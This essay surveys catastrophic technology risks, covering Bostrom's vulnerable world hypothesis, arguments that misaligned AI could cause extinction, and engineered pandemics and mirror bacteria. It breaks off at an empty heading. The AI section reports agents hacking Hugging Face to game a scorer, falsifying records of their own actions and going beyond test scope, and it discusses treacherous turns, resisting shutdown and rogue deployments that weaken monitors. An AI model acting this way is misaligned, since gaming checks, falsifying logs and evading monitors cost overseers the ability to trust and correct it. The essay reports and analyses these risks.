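"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50% in world economic output that lasts over a decade. As a share of population, that death toll would be more than double that of the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined. Humanity might still recover from such devastation, so the hypothesis could be true even if no technology posed an existential risk. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks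 it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability. In Type 1, or "easy nukes", individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction, for example with a bomb made of glass and metal. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so whatever the punishment, which today would mean over 8,000 people. A more destructive weapon can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to make. Most cities would probably survive if five people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, but civilisation would probably last only a few years if the same work produced a virus that could kill billions.

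In "safe first strike", or Type 2a, a few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it. Suppose that missile submarines were easy to track and missile launches were hard to detect. Whichever superpower attacked first could then destroy the other's weapons, and both would be afraid to wait. The scenario has some basis in history, since a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled a time in the Cold War when the United States knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were.

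"Worse global warming", or Type 2b, needs no powerful actor. If the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, emissions might warm the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. No single driver's emissions would make much difference, but all drivers' emissions together could ruin civilisation. Bostrom suspects that half the world's population would do something this harmful to save less than 1% of their income.

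The fourth type, Type 0, is an accident that nobody foresaw. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment starts a process that converts the planet into an exotic form of matter. Physicists consider the chance negligible, but their analysis could contain a mistake. Bostrom counts an accident as Type 0 only if the people involved would have gone ahead even if they had been cooperating fully. An atomic bomb that ignited the atmosphere would therefore be an unclear case, because fear of Germany might have made its builders take a risk they knew about.

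Only the strangelet disaster is plainly a design failure. "Easy nukes" is mainly misuse. In "worse global warming", the cars work as intended and the drivers mean no harm, so the failure is one of control.

Bostrom sees only two general solutions: policing good enough to stop almost any individual, and global governance strong enough to restrain states. He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everybody wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that hangs around the neck. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive, and officials can send police or a drone if someone seems to be preparing an attack. He gave the tag an Orwellian name on purpose, and he does not claim that such a system would be desirable overall.

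### Objections and replies

If inventions are like independent draws from an urn, no invention can make another safer, and nobody can predict which ones will be dangerous. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects this assumption of independence as unrealistic. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that technologies grow out of earlier ones in ways that experts can map, just as a mechanic knows where to look for a fault when a car's owner may have no idea which part has failed. Ćirković wants researchers to map where the dangerous inventions are so that people can avoid developing them.

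Bostrom had already conceded much of this. He suggests that the balls might have textures that hint at their colour, and that strings might connect some of them, so that drawing one pulls out others. People still disagree about how good a map could be. Experts have missed very large dangers before. Szilard had his idea just after reading that Ernest Rutherford, the most distinguished nuclear physicist of the time, had called atomic energy "moonshine". Nielsen cites Admiral William Leahy, who said, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off.

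Nielsen also imagines a planet with magnesium sand and a carbon dioxide atmosphere. Carbon dioxide smothers most fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, and anyone who could make a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the deserts alight. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect the danger until they understood the chemistry, and by then starting such a fire would be easy.

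Another objection is that defences improve too. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues that every dangerous invention probably has an antidote. Better vaccines and protective equipment could defeat an engineered virus, for example, without anyone watching the whole population. Faster progress would also shorten the wait for the antidote. If the wait is ten years and the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, the total risk is about 9.6%. If progress were twice as fast, the wait would be five years and the total risk about 4.9%.

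Faster progress loses its benefit if it also doubles the yearly risk. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a burst of new technology would significantly raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe for many years, although technology can also protect against such risks. There may be no defense against some dangers and no time to develop one against others. Bostrom imagines a blogger explaining how anyone could use a newly published laboratory result to cause mass destruction. The world might then have only hours or days to respond.

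The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he writes that he has yet to see data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking. He quotes Anders Sandberg, who also found no strong trend and calculated that nuclear weapons are about as lethal per dollar as AK-47 rifles. This is good evidence against a steady increase, but a sudden jump might not show up in past data. The first atomic bomb was such a jump, about a thousand times as powerful as earlier weapons.

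The strongest criticisms concern the surveillance. Governments have committed some of the worst massacres in history; the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20% of Cambodia's population. A world government with total surveillance could do the same on a larger scale, with no foreign power to stop it. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* adds that at least 15% of people might resist such a government, and that killing them would cause the devastation the government was meant to prevent.

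Ćirković fears that repression would also create more people who want to destroy civilisation. His main example is Ye Wenjie, a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. Ćirković recommends opposing totalitarianism to reduce the number of such people. But a novel is not evidence of how often this happens, and Bostrom estimates that even halving their number would cut Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows whether a future weapon would need one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation, and halving the group helps only if the number needed is between its new and old sizes. If the number needed is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range from one to 100,000, the chance of that is about 6%.

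Bostrom accepts that surveillance could protect tyrants. He suggests a system that works only if several independent parties agree, and he argues that one built carefully in calm times might be less dangerous than one built in a panic. These safeguards might restrain an ordinary government, but it is hard to see what would make a world government keep them. However, a reader replying to the forum essay points out that Bostrom calls surveillance in every country necessary only in a narrow case, such as a virus that could kill billions after a single release. These criticisms hardly apply to the much milder measures he also proposes, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories.

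In *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*, Manheim (2018) proposes the "Fragile World Hypothesis", in which certain kinds of complexity are themselves a risk because one failure can lead to many others. The danger may then not come from any one invention, and even a complete list of "black balls", technologies that are each catastrophic by default, would leave it out.

### Why researchers focus on design

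In his 2002 article, Bostrom wrote that a risk is more serious, other things being equal, if our actions can make it much more or less likely. Nobody can change the chance that a nearby star will explode, but the danger from a new technology depends partly on decisions its developers have not yet made.

The Cold War shows that the design of a nuclear force can affect how likely war is. Both superpowers wanted nuclear weapons that would survive a surprise attack. For a time the United States kept some of its bombers in the air around the clock, which was expensive and made an accidental or unauthorised attack more likely. Missiles in hardened silos were another option, but enough of them to guarantee retaliation might also be enough for a first strike, which would alarm the other side. Submarines could hide, so they made retaliation more certain and a first strike less tempting.

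Similarly, companies could sell DNA synthesis machines to anybody, or a few closely monitored firms could make DNA to order. Honest researchers would get their DNA either way, but a terrorist would find it much harder to get dangerous DNA from the monitored firms. Engineers could also make self-copying machines depend on a chemical that does not exist in the wild.

Such decisions are easiest to make early. Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh expect strong commercial incentives to develop many of these technologies, so they see the task as finding opportunities to steer them. There may be little time to do so. The Future of Humanity Institute pointed out in *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014) that only six years passed between Einstein's warning letter to President Roosevelt and the bombing of Hiroshima. By then Szilard and other scientists no longer controlled the work they had started. Szilard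 wanted to demonstrate the bomb over an unpopulated area, but the government used it on cities.

Good design by one developer achieves little if a careless rival then builds the same technology. The careful developer also pays the full cost of safety while the whole world benefits, so markets provide too little safety. Nielsen suggests taxing companies for the dangers they create, much as a carbon tax charges polluters, but he has not worked out how to tax harm that has not yet happened.

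## Could a badly designed AI system cause human extinction?

In Bostrom's 2002 example, a machine given a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a giant calculating device because its main goal has been replaced by a subgoal, gaining computing power. More computing power helps to solve the problem, but a machine with that as its main goal would have no reason to stop once it had the answer.

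The programmers in this story write down the wrong goal, but the developers of today's AI systems mostly don't write one down. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, have it attempt many different tasks, score the results, and adjust the numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The finished system may act as if it had a goal, picking actions that tend to bring about a particular result, but that goal isn't written anywhere in its code.

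Sometimes the score used to train an AI system measures the wrong thing. A cleaning robot scored on how few stains are visible may push rugs over them. Researchers call this specification gaming. In goal misgeneralisation, the score is right, but the system learns a different goal that coincided with the right one during training. A robot trained to fetch cups in a house where every cup was red might fetch red shoes in another house. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count both as misalignment, in which an AI system pursues something other than what people intended.

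A wrong goal that an AI system learns in training is harder to find and fix than a wrong line of code. The system may behave perfectly until its circumstances change, and developers can't correct the goal directly. They can only train the system again and check whether the result looks better.

The argument that a misaligned system could end humanity has four premises:

1. AI systems become better than people at planning and acting in the real world.
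2. Some of these systems have goals that differ from the ones their developers intended.
3. They resist correction, because correction would defeat those goals.
4. They gain enough power to do harm that nobody can reverse.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that the argument that a badly designed AI system could cause human extinction does not require the system to be conscious or to hate anyone. They also warn that people can easily move from claiming "serious harm" to claiming "extinction" without noticing that the second claim needs much more support.

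### Can AI systems outplan people?

AI systems can already complete long technical projects. Systems called agents carry out a task over many steps, using tools such as a computer. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI, reported in June that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. The same work would take people weeks.

In another evaluation that month, METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model completed some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research problem it chose poor measures of success. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The tasks were not hard enough to measure the upper limit of its abilities.

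That problem persists. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Software is a favourable case for AI, because a program either runs or fails and a system can try again at once. Outplanning a government or a company is harder, because people respond, keep secrets and change the rules. Sienicki and Sienicki call the ability to deal with this "strategic competence" and treat it separately from technical skill. The evidence for the first premise is therefore strong for technical work but much weaker for contests against people.

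### Do their goals differ from the ones people intended?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on a set of cybersecurity tasks, some of which had mistakenly been made impossible. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 of them then took part in an attack that broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI finding out why. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

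The agents could already get the answers to their tasks illegitimately, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had done so. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

This is specification gaming on a large scale. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill at a certain kind of security work, but the agents pursued a passing score. The agents understood what people wanted. According to Wijk and colleagues, they recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. Even so, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in. Teaching an AI system what people value does not guarantee that the system will act on those values.

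The incident also provides some evidence about the agents' ability to plan. They set up joint projects, divided the work and reached results that Wijk and colleagues think none of them could have reached alone. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments during the periods when it was active. But the agents sometimes fell into conflict when they tried to coordinate, and they made little effort to hide from the people running the test.

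Smaller incidents also provide evidence of misalignment. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a security challenge with internet access deliberately enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models got into outside organisations' systems. These four cases are weaker evidence of misalignment because the testers had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, then accidentally connected them to the internet.

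Such events seem to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other cases as serious as those four. But it relied on automated scans, and an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four.

All these incidents took place in cybersecurity tests, where developers had asked for hacking and often removed the usual safeguards. They show that trained systems can pursue the wrong thing very persistently, but not that any system has a goal of its own that it carries from one task to the next. The argument that AI could cause human extinction is much easier to make for systems that have such goals.

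### Would they resist correction?

Sceptics often object that an AI system has no reason to care whether it survives. Animals avoid death because evolution favoured ancestors that did, but computer programs did not evolve this way.

The usual reply is that a system can have reason to preserve itself without fearing death, because self-preservation can help it achieve almost any goal. Suppose a system runs a factory with the goal of producing as much as possible, and the owners decide to retrain it to save energy instead. The retraining would permanently reduce output, which is a bad result by the system's current goal. If resisting has some chance of success and a failed attempt would not reduce output any further, resisting serves that goal better than accepting the change.

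A simple model suggests that many different goals would give an AI system a reason to avoid shutdown. Suppose a system can bring about ten final outcomes, one by shutting down and the other nine by staying on. If each outcome is equally likely to be the one the system most prefers, it will prefer to stay on nine times in ten. Sienicki and Sienicki cite a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues which proves that the best strategies in some mathematical models tend to keep options open or gain power.

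But developers do not choose goals at random. They can reward a system for accepting shutdown, and a system that learned this well would be one of the exceptions. The proofs also cover only perfect strategies, which trained systems may not follow. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that a capable AI might resist correction, depending on its goal and the constraints on it, but that not every capable AI necessarily would.

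An AI system's resistance to its developers would be worrying if it were hidden. A weak system that openly fought its developers would lose, so one with the wrong goal might do better by cooperating until it was strong enough to resist. Grey and Segerie discuss this as the "treacherous turn". It makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring, since an aligned system and a misaligned one that was still too weak to resist would both pass.

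The evidence from Hugging Face is mixed. At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications. Whenever the agents' written reasoning gave a motive, it was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. But people who review an AI system's behaviour rely on the same records.

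The agents showed little concern for their own survival. Some risked failing their tasks, and a few ended their own runs early, to gather information that would help the others. The sceptics may be right that these systems have no drive for self-preservation, but the attack still happened.

### From a misaligned system to extinction

A system that plans well and resists correction still needs a way to affect the world. Sienicki and Sienicki call this "access", and it depends on what people connect the system to. A model that can only produce text has some influence because people may follow its advice, but an agent with passwords, money and control of equipment has far more.

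One possible route to power starts inside an AI company. Agents that do the company's research might set up an operation that nobody had approved, which evaluators call a "rogue deployment". They might then weaken the software meant to detect it and influence how the company trained its next models. If the company, and later governments and armies, handed more of their work to those models, the hidden operation could end up controlling weapons or essential industries. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk of rogue deployments, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

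Extinction would take still more. Sienicki and Sienicki break the path from a dangerous AI system to an existential outcome into stages:

1. An AI system starts a hazardous process.
2. The process has serious effects in the real world.
3. The effects spread widely.
4. People try to stop them and fail.
5. The result is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation.
6. Efforts to preserve what is left, or to rebuild, also fail.
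7. Humanity dies out, or permanently loses its prospects in some other way.

The stages may overlap or come in a different order, but each of the six steps from one to the next needs its own evidence. If every step had a 50% chance of happening once the previous ones had, a hazardous process would lead to an existential outcome about 1.6% of the time. At 90% for every step, the figure would be 53%. These numbers are only illustrations, and Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates of their own.

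The steps toward extinction have common causes, so success at one makes success at the next more likely. For example, an AI system that got past its developers' safeguards would probably also be better than average at defeating later attempts to stop it. It would therefore be a mistake to give every step a low probability simply because it sounds difficult.

The last steps deserve the most scrutiny. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, and let Q be the chance that humanity avoids every permanent loss if C happens. The existential risk is then

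P(existential outcome) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without C).

If P(C) were 10% and Q were 95%, the first term would be 0.5%. The risk of extinction would be lower still, because (1 − Q) also includes futures in which people survive but can never rebuild or regain control. Much of the disagreement about AI and extinction could therefore be about Q, even among people who agree on how likely a catastrophe is.

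A misaligned system might kill everyone because people could interfere with its plans, or it might destroy the conditions they need to live, as Bostrom's calculating machine does. People have similarly driven other species to extinction by clearing land for farms, usually without meaning them any harm.

### Gradual loss of influence and misuse

The second term in the equation covers existential outcomes that involve no sudden disaster. The main one is a gradual loss of human influence. Companies and governments might hand decisions to AI systems because the systems were cheaper and better at making them. Each handover could be sensible when it happened, but over time people might lose the skills, the institutions and eventually the practical power to change course.

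Grey and Segerie call this kind of danger a systemic risk because it comes from how society uses AI and does not require any one system to misbehave. A company that kept people in charge might lose business to one that did not, so even companies that saw the danger could find it hard to avoid handing control to AI.

People often delegate control without losing it permanently. Passengers rely on a pilot, but they can choose another airline, and voters can change the rules for all airlines. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a loss of influence would be existential only if people also lost every realistic way of getting it back. That condition is hard to meet, and nobody can say when it would be met.

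People could lose their influence without going extinct, and might live in comfort for a very long time, but they would depend on systems they could not redirect. If those systems later began to use land, energy or water that people needed to live, people could not stop them. This route to extinction is slower than a takeover and gives people longer to notice, but there may be no single moment alarming enough to make them act.

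In misuse, by contrast, the AI system may work as designed. Someone might use it to seize power, attack essential infrastructure, or get help with a biological weapon. Alignment alone does not solve this problem. Making a system reliably obey its user reduces the risk from misalignment, but it also makes the system more dangerous if the user wants to kill people. Developers therefore try to make their systems refuse some requests.

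### How much risk do current systems pose?

Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from its own models as low. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing, and that severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely to have escaped detection. If such misalignment had gone undetected, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

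The rating had been "very low" in Anthropic's previous report, according to a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic lists several ways it could be wrong. The models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, or new abilities might appear suddenly in larger models. The models might also recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, which would make their behaviour in tests a poor guide to their behaviour elsewhere.

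In October, METR, an outside reviewer, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Their review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, although it removed nothing.

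The reason for the low rating matters as much as the rating. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap, G, between what AI systems can do and what people can control:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Nobody has a scale for measuring both quantities, so the equation helps organise the question but cannot produce a number. A widening gap does not prove that a system is unsafe, because existing controls may be much stronger than necessary. But the equation helps show what METR's judgement depends on. If the risk is low because C_control is high, it may stay low as the models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues think the risk is low mainly because C_AI is low, and C_AI is rising quickly.

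AI could also speed up its own development. Better systems help researchers build the next ones, which help even more. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated R&D.

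Outsiders cannot easily check this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it might help other AI developers go faster. That concern is reasonable for a company worried about a race, but the removal means the public has to trust the company and a few evaluators.

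### Physical limits

An AI system depends on people to make its chips, maintain the buildings that house them and operate the power stations that supply them, and it cannot do this physical work by thinking alone. If a system killed everyone tomorrow, the power would soon fail and the system would stop. A system capable of outplanning humanity should be able to predict this.

Physical limits also slow the growth of AI. Sienicki and Sienicki note that even if AI finishes one part of a research project much faster, the whole project may still have to wait for experiments, new hardware or a budget decision.

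Defenders of the argument reply that an AI system could act through people by paying them, deceiving them, or giving them advice they were used to following. Companies want robots that can run factories and repair power lines, so the system could also remain useful and wait until people had built them. Some dangerous systems would not need to plan for their own survival. A powerful but badly designed system might destroy something that both it and humanity depended on.

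These replies make the physical limits less reassuring in the long run than they are now. But each describes a process that needs more time or more steps, which gives people more chances to notice a problem. A sudden takeover by software alone is hard to reconcile with an economy that still depends on people for most physical work. The danger is easier to see in a future where machines can maintain themselves.

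### Could people switch it off or adapt?

If an AI system misbehaves, its owners can usually turn it off. The Hugging Face attack supports this. Activity fell sharply once many of the agents' runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The agents had no lasting base from which to continue. The lack of useful results from the attack also contributed to the decline.

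Switching off an AI system works only if someone knows there is a reason to, knows where the system is running, and can manage without it. A system that runs in several places would have to be switched off in each of them. If hospitals, banks and power grids came to depend on one AI system, turning it off could itself be a disaster, so its owners might hesitate for too long.

People also learn from accidents. The UK's AI Security Institute no longer gives models internet access as a standard part of its cybersecurity tests. Developers and governments will presumably tighten other practices too as AI systems cause more incidents, so simply projecting today's failures into the future would exaggerate the risk.

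This is a good answer to failures that people can see, but a weaker one to a system that hides its aims, because developers might correct the visible failures and leave the ones they cannot detect. Learning also takes time. The 1,200 agents at OpenAI found one another and organised an attack on another company in about three days, but the investigators were still working out what had happened in August.

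Finally, people could adapt after a catastrophe. They live on every continent, in cities and on remote islands, and some could manage without electricity or trade. Sienicki and Sienicki regard this as the main reason the collapse of civilisation would not automatically mean extinction. Grey and Segerie also cite a 2020 analysis that gave an extremely low probability to a collapse from which humanity never recovered.

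A badly designed AI system might kill even the survivors of an initial disaster, because it could keep acting afterward. An asteroid cannot look for survivors, but an AI system that was still running could have a reason to do so if they might obstruct its goal. To find them all, it would need to keep machines or human helpers supplied almost everywhere for years. No current AI system has anything close to that reach.

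## Could engineered organisms cause human extinction?

Infected people spread a virus to one another, but it can't seek out survivors as a hostile AI system might. No disease has come close to killing everyone. The 1918 flu killed more than 50 million people and the Black Death killed over a quarter of Europe's population, but most people survived each pandemic.

### Why natural pandemics are unlikely to kill everyone

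To cause human extinction, a disease would have to reach remote populations, kill even people with rare genetic resistance, and evade detection, cures and other countermeasures. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, add that evolution may make this less likely. A pathogen that kills its hosts quickly has less time to infect others, so the deadliest strains often spread less well.

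Disease has occasionally wiped out entire species, including several amphibians and a rat on Christmas Island. The Western Abenaki lost 98% of their people when Europeans brought several new diseases to North America at once. But a 98% death rate worldwide would still leave about 160 million survivors, and Ord cites estimates of at most several thousand for the smallest population that could recover. To leave fewer people than that, a disease would have to kill roughly 999,999 in every million.

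Ord also relies on the survival record. In a passage quoted by the philosopher David Thorstad, he infers from the fossil evidence that natural disease had less than a 1 in 2,000 chance per century of causing extinction. He cannot tell whether modern life has raised or lowered that risk, but he thinks it unlikely to have reached 1%. He estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that natural pandemics will cause an existential catastrophe over the next century, mostly because civilisation might collapse and never recover.

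### What engineering could change

Some natural diseases kill nearly everyone who goes untreated, and others have reached almost every community on Earth. Millett and Snyder-Beattie know of none that combines the worst levels of lethality, contagiousness and resistance to treatment. Natural selection favours whatever helps a pathogen reproduce, and killing every host doesn't help it do that. An engineer with a different aim might try to combine all three traits. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* also points out that evolution changes a pathogen only a little at a time, whereas an engineer can make many changes at once.

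Some of the limits on natural pathogens would also apply to engineered ones. A pathogen's traits depend on one another, so a change that helps it spread may make it less deadly. Nobody could easily check in advance that a new disease would kill people of every age and in every climate. According to Transformer, experts doubt that even the world's best virologists could design such a pathogen today, though they are unsure how long that will remain true.

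The mousepox experiment of 2001 shows that researchers can make a dangerous discovery without looking for one. The purpose of the work was pest control, so a committee that asked only about its purpose would have had little reason to object.

### Accidents

Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, assessed the risks of research that makes pathogens more dangerous, often called gain-of-function research. It estimated that accidents in American laboratories doing this work had a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance of causing a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that a quarter of such research takes place in the United States, which makes the worldwide figure 0.008% to 0.4%. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of at least one such pandemic in a century would be between 0.8% and 33%.

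Extinction is much less likely. Gryphon calculated that an escaped flu virus might kill between 4 million and 80 million people, and other researchers have suggested that some modified pathogens might kill up to a billion. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that one in 10,000 of these pandemics would lead to an existential catastrophe, a figure they admit is "somewhat arbitrary". On that assumption, the existential risk from accidents is at most about 1 in 2.5 million a year.

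A low figure for accidents makes sense, because few laboratories have any reason to make something that could kill everybody, and an escape would normally start in one place. Ord is more worried. He concludes from past escapes that even laboratories at the highest safety level are not secure enough for pathogens that could cause a pandemic as bad as the 1918 flu, or worse. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, replies that nobody regards a repeat of 1918 as an existential catastrophe. Better containment would be worthwhile because millions of lives are at stake, but the record of escapes provides little evidence about the risk of extinction.

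### Misuse

Past accidents are a poor guide to deliberate misuse because an attacker could aim for the worst outcome. The attacker would need both the ability to make a pathogen that could cause human extinction and a reason to use it, and few people or governments seem to have had either.

States have been the most able to develop such organisms. In most years of the last century, at least one government was running an offensive biological weapons programme, and the Soviet programme employed 9,000 scientists at its height. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state programme had tried to make a weapon that could threaten humanity's existence, but they worry that a government might someday want one as a deterrent. Thorstad objects that nuclear weapons already deter attacks and are much easier to target. A secret pathogen would deter nobody, and a government that proved it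 had one would help its enemies prepare a defence. Thorstad also quotes an expert who judged that the Soviet programme never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle.

Small groups are more likely to want mass death for its own sake. The usual example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that it sought biological weapons to cause human extinction, but Thorstad says the research record shows that this was not its aim. The cult tried to turn anthrax into a weapon and failed. The anthrax letters of 2001, the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, killed five people.

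Biological attacks remain extremely rare even though American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine each year, which suggests that skill alone does not lead people to attack. But biotechnology is getting cheaper, and Ord worries that as more people gain the skills, the chance grows that one of them will want to kill on a huge scale. The spread of these skills would also mean that more people could develop tests and vaccines.

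### "Wildfire" and "stealth" pandemics

*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways a pandemic could bring down society without killing everybody directly. In a "wildfire" pandemic, a lethal and very contagious disease spreads so fast that essential workers are afraid to leave home. Food, water and electricity supplies then break down, and people who never caught the disease may also die. In a "stealth" pandemic, a virus spreads quickly but causes no serious illness for a long time, so most of humanity is infected before anyone recognises the danger.

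Gopal and colleagues think rapid vaccines and ordinary high-grade masks would fail in both cases. Protecting essential workers and looking for unfamiliar infections before people fall ill would address the two problems more directly.

Both scenarios describe the collapse of society, and extinction would require more than that. A wildfire pandemic would give isolated communities an obvious reason to close their borders, and some could feed themselves. Closing borders would be less effective against a stealth pandemic because the virus might arrive before the warning. But a long delay before illness would give scientists time to find a treatment if they detected the infection early enough. Neither scenario kills everyone, so the existential risk depends heavily on whether the survivors could rebuild.

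### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Life on Earth almost always uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. In a mirror bacterium, all these molecules would have the opposite form. No such organism exists, but scientists have made some parts of one, including mirror enzymes that can copy mirror genetic material.

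In December 2024 the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might be extraordinarily dangerous. JCVI's press release *Researchers call for global discussion about possible risks from "mirror bacteria"* (2024) summarises their reasoning. Immune systems in people, animals and plants recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so many basic defences might fail against mirror bacteria, whose molecules have reversed shapes. The viruses and microscopic predators that normally keep bacteria in check might also be unable to attack them. Animals and people could carry mirror bacteria from one ecosystem to another, and the environment could become a lasting source of infection.

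If this is right, several of the usual limits on a pandemic would not apply. People could catch the bacteria from soil or water, so avoiding other people might not protect a remote community. Rare genetic resistance might not help, because all human immune systems evolved against bacteria of the normal handedness. The bacteria might also kill the crops and animals that survivors needed. An accidental release could have all these effects.

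Adamala and her colleagues concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be so dangerous. They also recommended against research aimed at creating them, according to Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. The warning carries more weight because some of the people behind it, including Adamala, had worked towards mirror cells themselves. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation gave two universities nearly $4 million for such work, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists behind the warning believe nobody is now actively trying to make mirror bacteria.

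The atomic scientists had only a few years between realising that a bomb was possible and seeing one used. There should be more time with mirror life. RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) says that scientists might be able to develop it in 10 to 30 years.

Official and scientific bodies have taken the warning seriously but disagree on how strong the evidence is. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, rates the risks from mirror molecules as low and those from self-replicating mirror organisms as "extraordinarily high". It calls for international red lines well before anyone can make such an organism. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* advises working with China and avoiding secrecy, because mirror life could be a global catastrophic risk whoever created it.

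The US National Academies held a workshop in September 2025 and published the discussions as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), without trying to reach a consensus. One participant said that important evidence was still missing and that experts disagreed about the threat mirror cells would pose in nature. Another thought natural barriers might prevent anyone from making a self-replicating mirror organism. It is also unclear how well the slower, more adaptable part of the immune system would respond to mirror bacteria, or how the bacteria would compete for food. Many nutrients in nature have the wrong handedness for them, although *The Biologist* notes that a lack of predators might let them multiply anyway.

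Some chemists fear that alarm about mirror life will stop useful work. Mirror molecules break down slowly in the body, which makes them promising as drugs. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, is trying to build a mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that makes proteins. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (2025), he calls for an urgent effort to reconcile the opposing views. He thinks the research might also produce enzymes that break down plastic, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of Mirror Life*, but warns that some mirror molecules could be toxic or become pollutants. In Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*, Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, accepts that the risks deserve attention but thinks it is too soon for alarm or limits on research.

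These objections are a weak argument for making a mirror bacterium. Chemists can already produce mirror molecules without mirror cells, so banning the organism itself would do little to hold back medicine. It is harder to decide which research leading up to it should also be off limits. A mirror ribosome could make drugs easier to manufacture, but it could also bring scientists closer to making a living mirror cell. One speaker at the National Academies workshop suggested the mirror ribosome as a possible red line, while another thought it too early to settle on ways of reducing the risk. Scientists can gather some of the missing evidence safely, for example by testing how immune systems react to mirror molecules that cannot reproduce.

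### Does AI make a biological attack easier?

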